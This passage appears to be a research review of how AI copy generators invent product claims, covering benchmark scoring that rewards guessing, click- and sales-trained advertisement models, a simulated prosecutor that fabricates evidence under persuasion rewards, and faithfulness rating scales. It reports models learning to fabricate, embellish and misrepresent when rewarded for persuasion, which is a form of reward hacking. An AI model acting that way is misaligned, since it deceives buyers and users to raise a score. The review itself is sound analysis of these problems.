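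The theory covers only false statements, so a correct product weight recalled from memory doesn't count as an error. To measure how much a model relies on memory when it writes copy, an evaluator could replace a real brand name with an invented one and keep the rest of the record the same. General associations would mostly remain, but remembered specifications should disappear. Kalai and colleagues do not run such experiments.

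### Misread photographs

A photograph adds information to a short record, but the model can misread it. The only error rates here come from a small fine-tuned system, described in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images*. Adding the system's predicted garment attributes to the description prompt reduced the share of descriptions that contradicted those predictions from 12.7% to 7.1%.

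The predictions were often wrong. They covered 12 attributes with 399 possible values and scored 0.338 on macro F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Some labels, such as "Cotton", "Polycotton" and "Cotton Blend", are hard even for people to tell apart in a photograph. To measure how often the text was wrong about the garment itself, someone would have to compare listings written with and without the photograph and check the differences against the product.

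Instructions can add to the problem. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) includes a test in which a model must give a category, a short title and five to eight "clearly visible" aspects of a product. If a photograph clearly shows only four aspects, the model must either list too few or include one that is not clearly visible.

Scoring can create the same pressure. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes a system that turns photographs into structured listings, and it reports better completion rates and quality. The developers also trained the system to hallucinate less. If they had scored it on completion alone, a plausible guess would have scored higher than an empty field.

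### Why a guess can score better than an omission

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that language models in general keep guessing like this after later training because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

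Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of being right if it calls a backpack waterproof. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the guess an expected 0.4 points, against 0 for saying nothing. With t at 0.5, each mistake costs one point and the guess is worth −0.2. With t at 0.9, each mistake costs nine points and the guess is worth −5.

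The researchers found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A model writing a product description can avoid guessing about a feature by leaving it out, and few readers would notice. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore applies to copy only if the scoring rewards extra detail without checking it against the record, as it would if a rater scored for detail and never saw the record. They support their argument with mathematics and a review of existing tests, but they don't retrain a model under different scoring to see whether it guesses less.

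The later paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which learn from human preferences and then score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. This explanation fits marketing copy better than the exam comparison does, because copy has no answer key, but people choose between versions of it.

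*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites the work of Kalai and colleagues alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. That proof has little bearing on a six-line product record, because a template that only repeats the six attributes would always be faithful, and a language model could in principle do the same. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. If this ability extends to claims about product features, a developer could have the model drop the least certain ones.

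At least one newer test scores models roughly as Kalai and colleagues want. According to the website CodingFleet, the Omniscience Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and deducts nothing for "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests like this one will have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing.

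### Error rates when models write from a supplied document

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) includes the task closest to copywriting among recent tests. It reused 150 of the Yelp records and had newer models write overviews of the businesses. An LLM judge saw the six older overviews of the same business, with their human annotations, before deciding whether a new one contained a hallucination.

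Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, tested summaries of more than 7,700 articles in late 2025. Later results from Vectara's leaderboard are second-hand, from CodingFleet. In *EcomWriteBench*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models on 69 kinds of e-commerce writing at JD.com, including product content, customer service replies and delivery messages.

| Test | Task | Scoring rule | Results |
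|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues, 2025 | Overview of a business from its record | LLM judge flags any text with a hallucination | Gemini 2.5 Pro 4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13%, GPT-4o 20%, Llama 3.1 8B 51% |
| Vectara, late 2025 | Summary of at most 20% of the article's length | Detection model gives 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 above 10% |
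| Vectara's test as given by CodingFleet, May 2026 | Same | Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, November 2026 | 69 e-commerce writing tasks | Three LLM judges score fidelity from 0 to 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 7.42, Claude Opus 4.8 9.31, GPT-5.6 Sol 9.70 |

The percentages are shares of texts with at least one detected error, so they don't show how many claims were wrong.

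The rates from Tamber and colleagues could be too high or too low for marketing copy. They could be too high because the researchers removed every record on which none of the six older models had made an error, which left the harder ones. They could be too low because the prompt asked for an overview, and a request for persuasive copy may invite more additions. The judge also misses some errors. In a separate check on summaries, it passed 50 of 84 texts whose additions were absent from the article but supported by general knowledge. A product specification that a model adds to copy from its training data is the same kind of addition.

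Vectara's task is further from copywriting. A summary has to be at most a fifth as long as its source, while a product description often expands a few attributes into several paragraphs. Vectara's prompt also forbids inference and outside knowledge, which a seller's prompt may not do. These differences suggest that copy would contain more additions than the summaries. But some of Vectara's articles run to 32,000 tokens, and error rates rose with article length and complexity. A short product record is much easier to follow, so the 10% to 14% figures for leading models can't serve as an upper or lower bound for copy.

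Liang and colleagues study the relevant industry, but their scores don't measure how often texts contain errors. An average of 9.70 could result from serious errors in a few texts or slight ones in many. The average also includes tasks such as delivery messages, which leave less room for embellishment than product descriptions.

Several models that reason at length before answering had error rates above 10% in Vectara's ranking, but Vectara was comparing different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by running two models with it switched on and off. With reasoning on, fidelity rose from 8.88 to 9.28 for Qwen3.5-397B and from 9.37 to 9.50 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma was also one of the three judges, so the Qwen result is better evidence that reasoning improves fidelity in e-commerce writing.

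## How optimising copy for clicks and sales affects its claims

Online sellers can count how many people click on an advertisement or buy the product, and developers use those counts to train copy generators. The generator writes several versions of the copy, and either buyers choose between them or a model trained on past clicks predicts which one they would choose. The developers then train the generator to write more like the chosen version. Nobody compares that version with the product record, so a claim that attracts buyers can become more common in the copy whether or not the source supports it.

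### How selection spreads a claim

Suppose that a generator writes two drafts for each backpack, and that a share p of its drafts call the bag waterproof. When only one of the two drafts makes the claim, buyers choose that draft with probability w. The share of winning drafts that contain the claim is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

If buyers don't care about the claim, w is 0.5 and the share stays the same. If they choose the waterproof draft 60% of the time, the share grows. Suppose also that a generator trained on the winners repeats the claim as often as they did. Starting from one draft in ten, the claim would spread as follows:

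| Rounds of training | Drafts that say "waterproof" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 20 | 85% |

Few developers would collect buyers' choices twenty times, but reinforcement learning runs a similar cycle automatically. The model writes a batch of text, a scoring program rates it, and the software adjusts the model to produce more text like the higher-scoring examples before the next batch. A training run can repeat this a hundred times or more.

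A fairly weak check can stop the claim from spreading. If a reviewer rejects the waterproof draft in one of every six mixed pairs, that draft wins only half of them (0.6 × 5/6), and the claim's share stops growing. The reviewer also has to catch paraphrases, or the claim can spread in other words.

Buyers are in a poor position to check the copy against its source. People who click on a search advertisement haven't seen the landing page yet, and shoppers who compare two descriptions rarely know what is in the manufacturer's record. Returns and complaints would reveal some false claims, but they come later and aren't included in click counts.

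### Advertisements trained on clicks

Microsoft researchers saw the problem coming. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, trained a generator on about six million advertisements from Bing and then improved it with reinforcement learning. They didn't want to show bad drafts to real users, so they built a click predictor from some 207 million records of people clicking, or not clicking, on advertisements written by advertisers. They expected a generator trained on this predictor alone to learn attractive phrases such as "free shipping" whether or not the seller offered it. Their reward therefore had three parts:

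R = R_click + λ_h R_human + λ_c R_cons

R_click is the predicted probability of a click. R_human rewards each word that matches the advertiser's own text, which keeps the output close to the kind of advertisement the predictor was trained on. R_cons deducts points when the output contains a listed phrase, such as "free shipping" or "official site", that appears in neither the generator's input nor the advertiser's text. The two λ values set the weights of R_human and R_cons.

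To make the list, the researchers estimated how much each of the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the advertisements raised the predicted click rate. They then reviewed by hand the phrases that raised it most. They also trained one version of the generator without the phrase penalty.

| Generator | Predicted click rate | Advertisements that broke the phrase rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before click training | 0.290 | 7.42% |
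| Click training without the phrase penalty | 0.357 | 84.00% |
| Click training with the phrase penalty | 0.312 | 0.49% |

Without the penalty, almost every advertisement contained a word like "official" or "free". When the input also included the user's search query, the penalty cut the share of advertisements that broke the rules from 89.23% to 4.16%. It also removed about two thirds of the gain in predicted clicks.

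The 84% figure overstates how far claims in general would depart from the landing page. The researchers chose the listed phrases because they raised predicted clicks the most, so a generator trained to raise predicted clicks was almost certain to use them. Some of the offers may also have been true, since a shop can ship for free without mentioning it on every page. Even so, the increase from 7% to 84%, with the same starting model and landing pages, is the clearest evidence that click training can fill advertisements with unsupported offers.

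Professional judges rated 1,000 advertisements from the generator before click training and 1,000 from the version trained with the penalty. They found 93.4% of the first set and 94.8% of the second accurate, so click training with the penalty did no visible harm to accuracy. But the judges found 5.2% of the second set inaccurate, while only 0.49% of the advertisements in the automatic test broke a phrase rule. Most of the errors must therefore have involved wording that the rules didn't cover. The judges didn't rate the version without the penalty.

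One of the paper's examples shows how such a list can miss an error. A user searched for "bank america vet practice loans", and the landing page belongs to 1st Med Financial, but the generated title begins "Bank of America Veterinary Loans". Wang and colleagues present the advertisement as attractive and relevant to the query, although it names the wrong lender. Their formula treats the query as part of the input, so a rule of the kind they describe would not penalise a name that the user had typed.

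Alibaba's advertisement generator, *CREATER* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2022), learned from pairs of competing advertisements. For each pair, professional editors read a customer's review of a product and wrote two advertisements about one aspect of the product, such as taste. The company showed both to users and recorded which got more clicks. The researchers collected 43,985 pairs and trained the model on 70% of them, with an added loss that shrinks as the model learns to tell the winning text from the losing one. In a week-long test with over 12,000 advertisers, *CREATER*'s advertisements had a click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) 6.9% higher than the advertisers' own.

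Wei, Yang and colleagues write that 90 to 95% of the texts generated by this system passed a check that removed false, useless or harmful content before display. Murakami and colleagues report this as 5 to 10% of texts containing hallucinations, but some of the rejected texts may have been faithful but useless, and a plausible addition could easily have passed. Wei, Yang and colleagues do say that their texts were not always faithful, and that this lowered their ratings for informativeness and suitability. In one example, the customer's review describes fruit as fresh, sweet and reasonably priced, and the advertisement adds that the portion is big and that the fruit quenches thirst. They single out the thirst-quenching phrase as more attractive than the wording from other systems.

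Click training has since moved to large language models. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Meta tool that rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways. They took past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. They then adjusted a version of Llama 2 to maximise the average of

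r(x, y) − β KL − α length(y)

where r is the reward model's score for a new text y based on the original text x. KL measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of an earlier model, which had learned by imitating rewritten advertisements. The last term discourages long texts, and β and α are weights. In a ten-week test in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher than with the imitation model.

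None of the three terms compares the new text with facts about the product. The KL term may give some indirect protection, because the earlier model learned from instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten". Advertisers also see the suggestions before the ads run, and can edit or ignore them. A bookshop owner would probably notice an invented discount, but a seller with thousands of products or an agency working for an unfamiliar client might miss it.

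### A simulated market for electronics

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to product claims when a model learns from sales. They took product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category, using 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch for each product. El and Zou prompted the models to encourage customers to buy while staying true to the description.

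GPT-4o-mini played 20 shoppers, each with a short biography, such as that of a washed-up Shakespearean actor. Each shopper read two pitches, wrote down thoughts about them and chose a product to buy. The shoppers did not see the original description, so they could not penalise a pitch for departing from it.

The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two pitches for the same product and trained on the one most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that pitch. The second method, text feedback, added the task of predicting the shoppers' comments on both pitches. These comments might show which parts of a pitch had worked, whereas a shopper's choice applies to the whole text.

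Sales pitches for a Garmin watch case show how the claims could change. The experiment used both Llama and Qwen, and the example doesn't identify which model wrote the pitches. The pitch from before training doesn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the case is "made from high-quality materials", which is close to puffery. After text feedback, it has a "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description doesn't mention silicone, so this claim is unsupported. It may be true, since many watch cases are made of silicone, but a buyer could reasonably rely on it.

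El and Zou counted such cases by having GPT-4o compare every test pitch with its description and flag possible misrepresentation. The table gives the average of three runs of this detector. The sales column shows how far above 50% a trained model scored when its pitches competed with those of the untrained version.

| Model and training | Pitches flagged | Flagged per 1,024 | Relative rise | Sales, points above 50% |
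|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.91% | 9 | | |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 1.43% | 15 | 57.1% | 0.08 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 1.27% | 13 | 39.6% | 0.52 |
| Llama, untrained | 2.28% | 23 | | |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41% | 25 | 5.7% | 6.26 |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.60% | 27 | 14.0% | 5.93 |

The relative rises look large because the starting rates are low. Qwen's 57.1% rise is about five more flagged pitches in 1,024, and Llama's 14.0% rise is about three more.

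According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures appear to come from different training methods. Llama's 6.26-point sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased pitches flagged as deceptive by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which increased sales by 5.93 points. The sales increase means that shoppers chose the trained model's pitch about 56 times out of 100, not that they bought more products.

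The table doesn't show a clear trade-off between honesty and sales either. Qwen had the largest relative rises in misrepresentation, but its sales hardly improved. Three extra flagged pitches in 1,024 could account for at most 0.3 points of Llama's 5.93-point gain with text feedback, even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win. Nearly all the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier wording, or from unsupported claims that the detector didn't flag. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether the shoppers' choices caused the rise in misrepresentation or whether any further training would have done the same.

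### How far to trust the misrepresentation counts

For Llama, the detector's results vary between runs by about as much as the effect. In three runs, it flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of those written after text feedback. The whole 14.0% rise comes from the first run, as the other two show no difference.

Even this spread leaves out some of the uncertainty, because rerunning the detector doesn't measure how the results would vary with new products or another round of training. With a new set of 1,024 products, a count of 23 would typically shift by about five by chance alone.

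El and Zou also ran the experiment with shoppers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models had no contact with either group of shoppers, so their counts should have been about the same in both experiments. Qwen's count was 12 instead of 9, a difference half as large as the increase after rejection fine-tuning in the first experiment.

The second experiment contains the best evidence of a real effect. After text feedback, the number of Llama's flagged pitches rose from 25 to 37 (46.7%). The lowest of the three counts after training (33) was above the highest count before it (29). For the other three combinations of model and training method, the count rose by 6.0% to 10.7%, which is within the spread between runs. The count rose for all eight combinations in the two experiments. Training on the shoppers' choices therefore probably increased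 misrepresentation, but these counts don't show precisely by how much.

Another problem is that the detector checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises conduct that would likely count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, not whether the description supports each claim. The wording of this test is based on American consumer law. GPT-4o could classify an unsupported claim about silicone as too minor to deceive anyone and leave the pitch unflagged, so the true share of pitches with unsupported claims could be far higher than 1 to 3%.

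El and Zou also studied election speeches and social media posts. For these, they asked whether the text introduced figures that were missing from the source, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. After training with text feedback in the first experiment, Qwen's social media posts introduced such figures more often (4.79%, up from 1.66%), while Llama's did so less often (5.53%, down from 7.78%).

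The human check of the sales detector, GPT-4o, covered 20 pitches, ten of them misrepresentations. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on 18, missing two misrepresentations and wrongly flagging none of the acceptable pitches. But a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable pitches would also very likely flag none of ten, and in the full set it would raise about 20 false alarms, close to the total number of misrepresentations counted for Llama before training.

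El and Zou then asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The pairs covered 49 products, with one description from Llama before training and the other from Llama after training with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed attention checks chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated shoppers. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent in their significance test, although each person made about 25 and each product came up about 19 times, so the result is less certain than the p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

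At the rate the detector found, only about one of the trained model's 49 descriptions would contain a flagged misrepresentation. The human result therefore supports the claim that training on simulated shoppers makes copy more appealing to people, but it can't show that people prefer misleading copy. More appealing copy also doesn't have to be less faithful, since listings from the AI Realtor system appealed to readers while staying faithful on listed attributes.

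### Telling a model to sell

A model can also add claims without any training on sales, just because its instructions tell it to persuade. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 American readers of e-books and let each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the researchers asked them which books, if any, the system had promoted.

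| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
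| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 38.2% | 9.5% |

Participants would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance. The instruction to persuade roughly tripled that rate, and the warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Participants seemed content with their choices, since the share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between conditions. When the researchers revealed the study's purpose and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. The researchers didn't measure whether participants enjoyed the books. They couldn't deliver the books and paid out their price instead.

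Salvi and colleagues also classified how the assistants described each book. Two of their categories, embellishment and hard fabrication, closely match unsupported and contradicted claims. Embellishment is plausible praise about a book's critical reception or cultural importance that the catalogue can't confirm. Hard fabrication is a positive claim that conflicts with the catalogue, such as an inflated rating or the wrong genre. When told to persuade, the assistants embellished sponsored books more often than other books, by 43 percentage points. For hard fabrication the gap was 3 points. These figures compare sponsored books with other books, so they don't measure how often either kind of claim occurred overall.

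The definitions probably explain much of the contrast. An assistant contradicts the catalogue only when it gets a catalogued detail wrong, such as the rating, genre or plot, and it has the correct details in its input. The catalogue contains little or nothing about what critics thought, so almost any claim about their opinions counts as embellishment, and an assistant can praise a book at length without contradicting the catalogue. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average, which left more room for additions.

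Some of the embellishments may have been true. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and the models' training data probably included information about many of those books.

Embellishment also doesn't seem to have sold the books. The techniques most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Among the techniques that praised the sponsored book, only linking it to the reader's tastes had a significant association. The models chose their own techniques in each conversation, so these associations don't prove cause and effect. But they give a seller little reason to think unsupported praise is worth the risk.

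### What reduces the effect

Developers can't rely on model providers to prevent this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job for election speeches as unsafe but accepted the one for sales pitches.

The fullest comparison of remedies comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a courtroom using records of historical trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had to rely on a fixed list of evidence, much as a copywriter has to rely on a product record. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. In the basic version, the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on the change in that probability over three exchanges.

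After 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a sceptical juror, the number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The change in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. False information and logical argument were both among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in belief, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

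The fabrication also carried over to selling. The researchers put the models trained as prosecutors in a different simulation, in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house and the true values of five features are known. Both models fabricated substantially more claims than before, and the larger one more than twice as many, although neither had trained on houses.

The remedies differed mainly in how well they survived further training:

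- **Instructions.** Before any reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced the number of unacceptable ones per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger. The benefit faded as training went on. In some cases the model's written reasoning listed the forbidden tactics correctly, and its argument then used them anyway.
- **Clean examples.** Training first on 614 arguments without unacceptable tactics, with the instructions still in the prompt, helped more. Examples from GPT-5.4-mini cut such tactics by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger, but this too wore off when the later reward counted only the juror's belief.
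- **Practice at spotting fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at judging whether a claim was in the evidence, yet used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.
- **A penalty in the reward.** With the instructions still in the prompt, deducting 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic reduced their number by 56.7% and 55.3% after 200 steps. When the models had also trained on the examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

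The failure of the fabrication practice is surprising because the models had partly lost the ability to recognise their own fabrications. When asked whether a fabricated claim was true, models from later in training made more mistakes than earlier ones, and all of them did worse when questioned in the middle of a trial. Some fabrications were therefore errors rather than deliberate lies. But restoring the models' ability to recognise fabrications didn't help while the reward still favoured whatever persuaded the juror.

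The penalty made the prosecutors less persuasive. With the penalty and the instructions, the change they produced in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, whereas with neither it had grown by three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger. Starting from the GPT-5.4-mini examples recovered some of the loss, with increases of 31.0% and 48.5%. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss in predicted clicks when they penalised "free shipping".

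The penalty also worked better against coercion, such as pressing the juror to "update your belief", than against false or distorted information. This may be partly because the penalty counts each tactic only once per trial, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence incurs no further penalty for inventing five more. A developer who adapts the method to product descriptions could instead penalise every unsupported claim.

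These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because Wei, Desai and colleagues used the same Qwen model as the juror, as the judge that applied the penalty and as the judge that counted unacceptable tactics afterwards. A prosecutor could have lowered its count partly by learning wording that this judge misses but that a different judge or a human rater would be more likely to notice.

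## How rating scales separate faithfulness from fluency and informativeness

A description with invented features can read as smoothly as an accurate one, and the extra detail may make it seem more useful. If raters give only one score for overall quality, an evaluator can't tell whether a low score is due to poor grammar, missing warranty information or an invented feature. Many evaluators therefore collect separate scores for fluency, informativeness and faithfulness.

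Fluency depends only on the text. In *WikiTableT* (2020), which covers Wikipedia sections generated from tables of facts, raters saw only the generated text when they judged its grammar and coherence. They also saw the source data when they judged faithfulness. Hiding the source keeps raters from lowering a grammar score because they noticed a wrong date.

Faithfulness and informativeness both require a comparison with the source, but in opposite directions. For faithfulness, the rater goes through the claims in the text and looks for each one in the source. For informativeness, the rater goes through the facts in the source and looks for each one in the text. As fractions:

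faithfulness = supported claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text

informativeness = source facts that the text conveys ÷ all facts in the source

Researchers who generate text from tables call these precision and recall.

Here are two invented descriptions of the backpack, whose record has six attributes. The first is short:

> A navy nylon backpack with a capacity of 22 litres.

The second is fuller:

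> This navy nylon backpack holds 22 litres, weighs 680 grams and fits a 14-inch laptop. It has waterproof fabric, padded straps and a hidden pocket.

The short description makes three claims, and the record supports them all. The fuller description makes eight claims. The record supports five of these but not the waterproof fabric, the padded straps or the hidden pocket. The fuller description also leaves out the warranty.

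| Description | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Fuller | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Both descriptions are fluent, and the average of the two fractions is nearly the same, at 0.75 for the short description and 0.73 for the fuller one. Reporting only the average would therefore hide the three additions. Faithfulness alone would also be a poor guide, because "This backpack is navy" gets a perfect score while conveying only one of the six facts.

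In most human evaluations, raters read the whole text and choose a point on a scale instead of counting unsupported claims. The result depends on how the question is worded and how carefully the raters check the claims.

### Five scores for each product description

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2022), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Generate Persuasive, Faithful, and Informative Ad Text*, tested all these qualities on product descriptions. They collected 200,000 products of 20 types, such as shirts, shoes and kitchen goods, from an English-language shopping service. Each product had a photograph and up to ten text attributes: title, product type, classification, brand, keywords, colour, size, model number, part number and weight. Sellers had described each product both in bullet points, averaging 87 words, and in a paragraph, averaging 91 words.

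The researchers trained BART, a language model that predates prompted chatbots, on 180,000 of these products. One version received the text attributes, another received the attributes and the photograph, and an "image only" version received just the photograph. Three test sets became progressively less like the training data:

- The main set had 10,000 other products of the same 20 types.
- The "Xtreme" set had the 4,266 of those products whose descriptions didn't overlap with the training descriptions.
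- The out-of-domain set had 1,000 sarees, 1,000 computers and 1,000 mobile phones, none of which were among the training types.

Koto and colleagues hired four raters with master's degrees and drew 50 products at random from each test set. For each product, raters saw the photograph, the attributes and four descriptions in shuffled order. One description was the seller's own text, and the others came from the three versions of BART. Two raters scored the bullet points and two scored the paragraphs, producing 2,400 annotations. Each rater was paid $50 for 600 descriptions, or about eight cents each.

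| Aspect | What the rater judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "the description is fluent and grammatically correct" | Slider, 0 to 100 |
| Attractiveness | "the description is interesting and eye-catching" | Slider, 0 to 100 |
| Persuasive words | "the description uses persuasive words or phrases" | Yes or no |
| Faithfulness | "information in the description is captured by the image and the attributes" | Slider, 0 to 100 |
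| Informativeness | "the description is informative and complete relative to the available attributes" | Slider, 0 to 100 |

The wording for faithfulness and informativeness matches the two fractions fairly well, but the raters didn't count anything, so a slider at 60 doesn't mean that the source supported 60% of the claims. The question about persuasive words is about whether the description contains sales language, so a description could get a "yes" without making anyone want the product. The paper reports all results on a scale from 0 to 1.

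### Descriptions written from a photograph alone

The scores separated most clearly in the bullet points for sarees, computers and phones:

| Text | Fluency | Attractiveness | Persuasive words | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Image only | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Attributes | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
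| Attributes and image | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The image-only model's copy was about as fluent as the sellers' and used persuasive language more often, but little of it matched the product. An evaluator who considered only fluency and persuasive language would have ranked this model first.

Koto and colleagues do not print any of the model's bullet points, so its exact errors are unknown. The model had learned what sellers write about products such as dresses and phone accessories, and it could have produced the same kind of text for a saree or a phone. That mistake would not make the English worse or rule out phrases such as "perfect gift".

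The raters saw attributes that the image-only model never received. This helps explain the model's low informativeness, since a photograph rarely shows a part number or weight. It doesn't explain the low faithfulness, because the raters accepted support from either the photograph or the attributes.

The same pattern appears on familiar products, though the gap is smaller. In the main test set, the image-only bullet points scored 0.82 for persuasive words and 0.43 for faithfulness, against 0.77 and 0.54 for the sellers. The paragraphs for unfamiliar products were easier to recognise as poor because they scored low for both faithfulness (0.17) and attractiveness (0.25, about half the sellers' 0.49).

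### When the model also reads the attributes

According to the paper's abstract, modern language models can write fluent and persuasive advertisements that are less faithful and informative, especially for unfamiliar products. That describes the image-only model well. The model that read the attributes did nearly the reverse on unfamiliar products, as its scores relative to the sellers' text show:

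| Aspect | Bullet points | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Attractiveness | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Persuasive words | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Faithfulness | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Informativeness | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The generated bullet points fell further below the sellers' own in fluency and persuasive language than in faithfulness, and the generated paragraphs were as faithful as the sellers'. Adding the photograph changed little. With it, the generated bullet points scored 0.18 below the sellers' in fluency and 0.04 below in faithfulness.

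For unfamiliar products, the model may have copied more from the title and keywords, which would produce text that is supported by the source but awkward. The title, keywords and brand contributed most to its automatic scores when the researchers added attributes one at a time.

On unfamiliar products, this model's automatic scores dropped far more sharply than its faithfulness ratings. The overlap score ROUGE-1 fell from 58.9 on the main test set to 17.5 on the unfamiliar products, while the raters' faithfulness score for the same bullet points went from 0.56 to 0.53.

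Small differences in these tables mean little because each score comes from two people rating 50 products, and the paper gives no margins of error. The attribute-reading model's loss of 0.06 in faithfulness could be chance, but the image-only model's loss of 0.46 is too large to dismiss.

### Why the sellers' own text scored low

The sellers' descriptions scored between 0.52 and 0.60 for faithfulness across the three test sets and two formats. The sellers knew things about the product that the attributes left out. The attributes were often sparse, listing a weight for only 21% of products and a size for 70%. About 87% of the words in the bullet points did not occur in the attributes, although many of those would be paraphrases or ordinary words such as "and".

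One record is for a pink digital clock. The seller's bullet points mention a snooze function and a backlight that stays on for about three seconds, neither of which is in the attributes. The seller presumably had the clock or its manual. For the same clock, the output of the model given the attributes included promises of delivery in 10 to 15 days and returns within 30 days. The record doesn't mention delivery or returns, so these promises and the snooze function both count as unsupported in a faithfulness score, though the seller's statement is much more likely to be true. Koto and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't always capture truth and suggest giving raters a search engine or product catalogue.

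The paper also treats the sellers' scores as an upper bound and concludes that BART did about as well as it could, given its training text. But BART exceeded this bound several times. When it was given only the attributes, its paragraphs in the "Xtreme" set scored 0.60 for faithfulness, compared with 0.53 for the sellers'. A plain list of the attributes should score close to 1, the maximum. The sellers' scores show how faithful human copy normally is, and a generator can easily be more faithful.

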